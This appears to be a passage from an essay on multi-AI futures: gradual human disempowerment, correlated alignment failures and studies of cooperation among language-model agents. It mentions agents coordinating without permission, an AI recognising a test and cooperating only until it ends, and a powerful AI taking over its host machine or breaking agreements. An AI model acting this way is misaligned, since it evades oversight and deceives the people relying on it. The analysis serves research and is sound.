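Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future without any AI trying to take it. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AIs replace people in these roles, the institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

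The changes can reinforce one another. If automated companies pay most of the taxes, a government has a reason to give them the rules they ask for, and those rules may speed up automation. People may also become less able to notice problems. In an example from Trivedi and colleagues, junior radiologists learn to read scans with an AI's markings on them, so the AI shapes what they notice. Their senior colleagues get less practice working without it and catch fewer of the errors it misses. When the doctors confirm the AI's suggestions, it learns from that.

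Strategy-stealing offers little protection here because it preserves the influence people get from owning things, but not from being needed. Suppose one household earns 100 a year in wages and owns nothing, while another earns 50 in wages and 50 from investments. If AI reduces wages to zero and multiplies investment income by ten, the second household gets 500 and the first gets nothing. Even if the first household had a perfectly aligned AI that could copy the world's best investor, the household would have no money to invest.

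The household may still have a vote, and its AI could warn it early and help it organise with others. This is Christiano's reply to Critch again, and it is most convincing while governments still depend on ordinary people. After that, countries may come to resemble some oil-rich states, whose governments can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much. Many of these governments give citizens little say. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. So timing may matter a great deal, and people who secure a claim on the new wealth before they lose their bargaining power could do well even if nobody needs their work afterwards.

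### If one of the AIs fails

All this assumes that each AI is aligned with its principal. With several AIs, developers have to succeed several times. Suppose there are five, and each has a 0.1 chance of turning out misaligned, independently of the others. The chance that all five are aligned is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

and the chance that at least one is aligned is

1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999.

If one misaligned AI can ruin everything, for example by releasing a virus that nobody can stop, all five AIs have to be aligned. Five AIs are then much more dangerous than one, which has a 0.9 chance of being aligned. To raise the chance that all five are aligned to 0.9, developers would have to reduce each AI's chance of failure from 0.1 to about 0.02. If one aligned AI can protect everybody, only one of the five has to be aligned, and having five is a great advantage. If the aligned AIs have to outnumber the others,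 the chance of success is about 0.99.

Strategy-stealing suggests another possibility, in which each AI keeps its fifth of the world's influence. People would then retain 90% of that influence on average, the same as with a single AI. The risk that they lose everything would fall from 0.1 to 0.00001, but the risk that at least one group loses its share would rise from 0.1 to 0.41.

Trivedi and colleagues discuss the objection that many interacting AIs have more ways to fail and are harder to oversee. They answer that a single AI leaves no backup if its alignment is subtly wrong. They are right, but a backup is useful only if it doesn't fail at the same time and for the same reason.

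That is doubtful for AIs from the same industry. Developers use similar designs and human feedback methods, and train on much of the same text. They sometimes train one model on another's output, and several of the five AIs might be copies of one model. Competition could also lead all the developers to skip the same safety tests.

Suppose there is a 0.08 chance that a shared flaw makes all five AIs misaligned. If the flaw is absent, each AI independently has about a 0.022 chance of failing, so its overall chance of failure is still 0.1.

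| What has to be true | Independent failures | Possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| All five are aligned | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| At least three are aligned | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| At least one is aligned | 0.99999 | 0.92 |

The shared flaw makes it more likely that all five AIs are aligned, because they now tend to fail together. But it also raises the risk that none is aligned from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 12, which removes almost all of the safety gained by having five.

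A shared flaw may also be hard to notice. The Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that when similar AIs check one another's work, an unusual input can mislead them all at once. To the people supervising them, it looks as though several systems have examined the question and agreed. Using AIs from different companies would help only to the extent that their training differed.

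## Do today's AI systems cooperate across different values?

Suppose the orchard town's AI pumps so much water that the river runs dry. The AI may place little value on the wetlands, it may have failed to predict the effects of pumping, or the town may have told it to take as much water as it could. Only the first is a clash of values. Researchers can easily confuse these three causes in experiments with *language-model agents*, which use a language model to choose their actions. Models from rival developers differ in ability as well as in any values they have. Researchers can hold ability constant by giving copies of one model different prompts, but the copies may then only act out the values in their prompts, and not always well.

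### Do rival models have different values?

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, giving every model the same prompts. One game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chose each round to cooperate or defect (cheat). OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. The models behaved much more alike in games where players gain by coordinating their choices.

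The two models faced different opponents, so the gap may not come only from a difference in values. GPT-5 Nano was one of 16 mostly small, cheap models that played one another, with five trials per pairing in each game. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of nine frontier models that played only fixed strategies, such as always defecting, with a single trial of each. Opponents matter because Claude cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and only 4.5% after a defection. They don't explain the whole gap, since GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated even with a cooperative partner. The paper's trial counts are also inconsistent, with 51,906 reported in total but 54,560 for the larger of its two parts.

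Cooperation rates also varied among models from the same company. Anthropic's small models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger ones about 70%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 57%. The rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50% to 1.5% over several generations. A principal who upgraded an AI might therefore find that the new model negotiates very differently.

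The last round is revealing because defectors no longer face retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as a goal in itself, but acknowledges that the model may not have worked backwards from the end of the game.

Other experiments rank the developers differently. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments, in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made almost 32,000 decisions. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) describes Google's models as aggressive in these tournaments and OpenAI's as cooperative. An earlier experiment tested models from 2024 in a donor game, where players can give something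 up so that others gain more. Claude cooperated most, followed by Gemini and then GPT. But GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four newer models that Zúñiga Bolívar tested. If developers had given their models stable attitudes to cooperation, these rankings should agree better.

Instructions and the type of game can affect cooperation more than the model's developer does. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in games played only once, with instructions to maximise their own points. The recent models nearly always defected, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had cooperated about 70% of the time in Affonso's repeated games.

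Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked about values more directly in *Beyond Alignment*. They gave 223 questions from the World Values Survey to five agents told to answer as people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. They scored the agents' average disagreement from 0 for identical answers to 100 for opposite extremes on every question. The most common human answers in the five countries score 44. Each of 18 models played all five parts, and their scores ranged from 20 to 36. Random variation alone could produce scores of 7 to 15.

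Xu and colleagues then tried all 1.89 million ways of assigning the 18 models to the five parts. The most diverse mixture scored less than two points above the most diverse single model, so using several developers' models added little to the differences that the prompts had created. But the agents were imitating nationalities, so the result doesn't show what the models value when nobody assigns them a role.

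In *CoopValue*, Tang and Yeh come closer to measuring that. They tested 24 models from eight families on 1,778 cooperative scenarios, each setting two values against each other. The values come from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten, which includes benevolence, power, security and tradition. Tang and Yeh argue that researchers should study models' values in interaction as well as in dilemmas that a model faces alone.

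Today's rival models play games differently enough to test whether they can make deals with each other, but it is much less clear that their values differ enough to test whether those values are compatible.

### Rival models with selfish goals

Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defected in single games, then tested whether different arrangements could make them cooperate. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The models played four games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a game about contributing to a public good. The researchers ran every match-up three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

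The table shows what share of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that score well become more common, as they might if users switched to them.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| One game, with no help | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
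| New partners, with records of past play | 23–32% | Not measured |
| A mediator that can play on the models' behalf | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments that depend on each player's moves | 80% | 100% |

So AIs from rival companies can cooperate while each pursues its own score, as bargaining theory predicts. The models designed the contracts and mediators themselves by proposing designs and voting on them. But they didn't have to find a way to enforce the contracts, because the software carried out each one exactly.

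The contracts didn't benefit all the models equally. On a scale where 100% is the payoff from full cooperation without payments, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% and GPT-4o 45%. A model can exceed 100% because the others may pay it. All the models had the same instructions, so GPT-4o probably did worse because it bargained and played less well. In a real negotiation, its principal would have been worse off as a result, however well GPT-4o understood what the principal wanted.

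This experiment gave the models opposed interests, but they were all trying to earn points, and one model could always compensate another by transferring some. Conflicts between different values may be harder to settle this way. If the people of the wetland town thought the river was sacred, they might refuse to allow a dam no matter how much the orchard town paid.

Affonso's bargaining games have a similar limitation, because models can do badly in them without valuing different things. In one game, two players each name the share of a pot that they want. If the shares add up to no more than the whole pot, both get what they asked for, and otherwise they get nothing. The models' average demands ranged from 32% to 51%, and those that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma didn't demand less. Two models that each demanded 32% would leave more than a third of the pot unclaimed, and two that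 each demanded 51% would get nothing.

Other researchers have tested agents that can read each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which code analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), however, language models wrote programs that analysed an opponent's code and adapted to it.

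That makes program equilibrium look more practical, at least for short programs written for a game. But *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* suggests that such strategies will recognise each other and cooperate when their conditions for cooperation are similar. AIs with different values might write different conditions, and each might then mistake the other for a cheat.

### Sharing a resource

In GovSim, a simulation from 2024, agents fish from a shared stock for up to 12 months and must leave enough fish to breed. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a few of the original models kept the stock alive, and that the others failed mostly because they couldn't reason about the long-term effects of fishing. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) reports that larger closed models survived more often. Both findings suggest that success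 in GovSim depends more on a model's ability than on its values.

One way to control for ability is to build each team from a single model, as *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does with GPT-4.1 and three other models. But agents can fail to cooperate even when they have the same values and abilities. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four copies of a model produced spare electricity by day and needed more at night. Each was instructed to keep its own supply running but had no instruction to protect their shared reserve. The copies drained the reserve even though restraint would have served each of them better.

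*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes the opposite problem. Five agents manage a fishery by writing rules as short programs and voting on them. In the hardest version, the catch can't support all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would save the group by removing members, but almost never passed them. They raised ethical concerns throughout, so shared values may have prevented a solution. But the researchers could steer how willing the agents were to make sacrifices, so the agents' reluctance may not be a settled value.

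*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied much larger groups. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies for three games, half under instructions to be selfish and half under instructions to serve the group.

In one of the games, greedy players take twice as much of a shared resource as restrained players. Let c be the fraction of players who hold back and s the stock as a fraction of its maximum. After the harvest and regrowth, the next round's stock is

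(3/2)cs − (1/2)c²s².

If no more than two-thirds of the players hold back, the stock dwindles towards zero. If three-quarters always hold back, it settles at about 44% of its maximum. The group can therefore survive with some selfish members, as long as the others don't copy them.

Willis and colleagues tested this by simulating 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher scores. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and left nearly everyone worse off. In the public-goods game, a player gives up 1 to add 2 to a pot that the group shares equally. The player gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so there is less reason to contribute in a larger group. Players also saw only how many others had cooperated, so they couldn't single out a player who hadn't contributed.

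In *CoopEval*, by contrast, copying what succeeded increased cooperation, because the players could retaliate against a known partner or sign a contract. The effect of competition seems to depend heavily on whether players have such options.

### Groups with different values

Zúñiga Bolívar had four models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma. Each model's strategies played only against each other, so attitude varied while the model stayed the same. Successful attitudes gradually replaced the others in groups of 12, and Zúñiga Bolívar ran each condition 500 times.

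When a group started with four players of each kind and the prompts were plain, aggressive strategies took over in 2% of runs for three of the models and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chance would give 33%. The cooperative strategies did well partly because they cooperated selectively. Claude's cooperated with each other 99% of the time but with aggressive ones only about 30%.

This advantage disappeared in harsher conditions. When eight of the 12 players started aggressive and a tenth of all moves went wrong at random, aggression won 52% to 77% of the runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with 67% expected by chance. Mistakes are damaging because a player that retaliates can't tell an accident from a betrayal.

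Prompts also had a large effect. When Claude was asked to criticise and rewrite its own strategies, aggression won 23% of the balanced runs instead of 2%, even though the model and assigned attitudes were the same.

Some studies assign a wider range of values. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed 25 agents in a community with three factories. Each agent needed about one unit of resources a day to survive, and the factories together could produce at most 25, provided they had enough workers. If the factories had been equal and the agents evenly spread among them, output would have been only about 17 units a day, so the community was likely to run down its savings. Agents could give each other resources or attack each other.

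Zhang and colleagues used prompts to strengthen or remove one of Schwartz's values at a time. When they removed benevolence or security from every agent, the population soon collapsed. Removing tradition caused a brief boom, and conformity made little difference. They also varied how many agents had a changed value, and outcomes shifted abruptly when about a quarter lacked benevolence or about three-quarters had a strong desire for power.

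This is some of the most relevant evidence on value compatibility, and it suggests that the kind of disagreement may matter more than the amount. A community might cope with members who disagree about tradition but not with a sizeable minority who don't care whether the others survive. But the agents all ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of Tewolde and colleagues' single games, while newer models almost never cooperated, so the tipping points may differ for current models.

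In *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied how diverse the agents' values were in groups of 4, 10 and 30 agents running on Llama 3.1 70B, another 2024 model. The agents talked freely for 25 rounds and then proposed rules for their community. Groups with a balanced mix of values scored highest on a combined measure of discussion depth, rule quality and resilience. Groups with similar values came next, and groups with no assigned values came last. Agents with a single value mostly talked to others who shared it, while agents with two related values linked these clusters.

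Huang and colleagues call the work exploratory and don't report how many times they ran each condition. They also warn that extreme diversity causes instability, but the scores they report keep rising with diversity, even for the most diverse groups. Most importantly, the agents had nothing scarce to divide, so the study doesn't test whether an agent that values power and makes a discussion more interesting would still take all of a shared resource such as water.

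The effect of a group's values may also depend on the models' ability. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared altruistic, selfish and evenly mixed groups that shared a resource, and found that a group's makeup affected larger and smaller models differently. A result from one model may therefore not apply to a more capable one, even with the same assigned values.

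Assigning values by prompt is unreliable. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), agents discussed subjects such as work, technology and education, and in nearly half of cases they failed from the start to show their assigned values. Xu and colleagues found that agents' answers also became more alike once they could see one another's. Agents assigned diverse values may therefore disagree little. If the wetland town's AI drifts towards the orchard town's opinions, the two AIs will cooperate smoothly, but the wetland town will no longer have an AI that represents it.

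Cooperation can hide differences in agents' motives. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) points out that agents may all contribute to a common fund because they copy one another, because they share an expectation that everyone should contribute, or because they hope for favours in return. Cooperation of this last kind is only a modus vivendi, which may end if the favours stop.

AIs might also stop cooperating because they judge cheating differently. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) found that older models from different families followed different norms when judging people in donation games. If one AI refuses to help a known cheat, a second AI that blames every refusal will treat the first as a cheat too and stop helping it, though neither has exploited anyone. The study simulated populations in which everyone followed the same norm, so it doesn't show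 how often this would happen in a mixed population.

### From games to real power

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many agents being tested at one developer had coordinated without permission. This shows what similar agents can do together, but it is only weak evidence about agents with different values.

In a better test, researchers would train AIs of equal ability to hold different values, instead of assigning the values by prompt, and would give them something scarce that they wanted for different reasons. They would also need to repeat the test with groups of different sizes. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction can create new biases or overturn individual models' preferences, and that these effects don't grow steadily with the number of agents.

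Even that experiment might not predict the behaviour of far more capable AIs. Familiar games may be a poor guide to new situations. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested did best in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because it is simple or because their training data contained many discussions of it. A more capable AI might also recognise a test and cooperate only until it was over.

The larger difficulty is that an agent in these games can win only points. It can't take over the computer that runs the game, cancel a contract after signing it or become powerful enough to ignore the other players. An AI with real power might be able to do all three. We could infer little about what it would do then from its record of keeping agreements, because keeping them may also have been the best selfish choice while it was weak.
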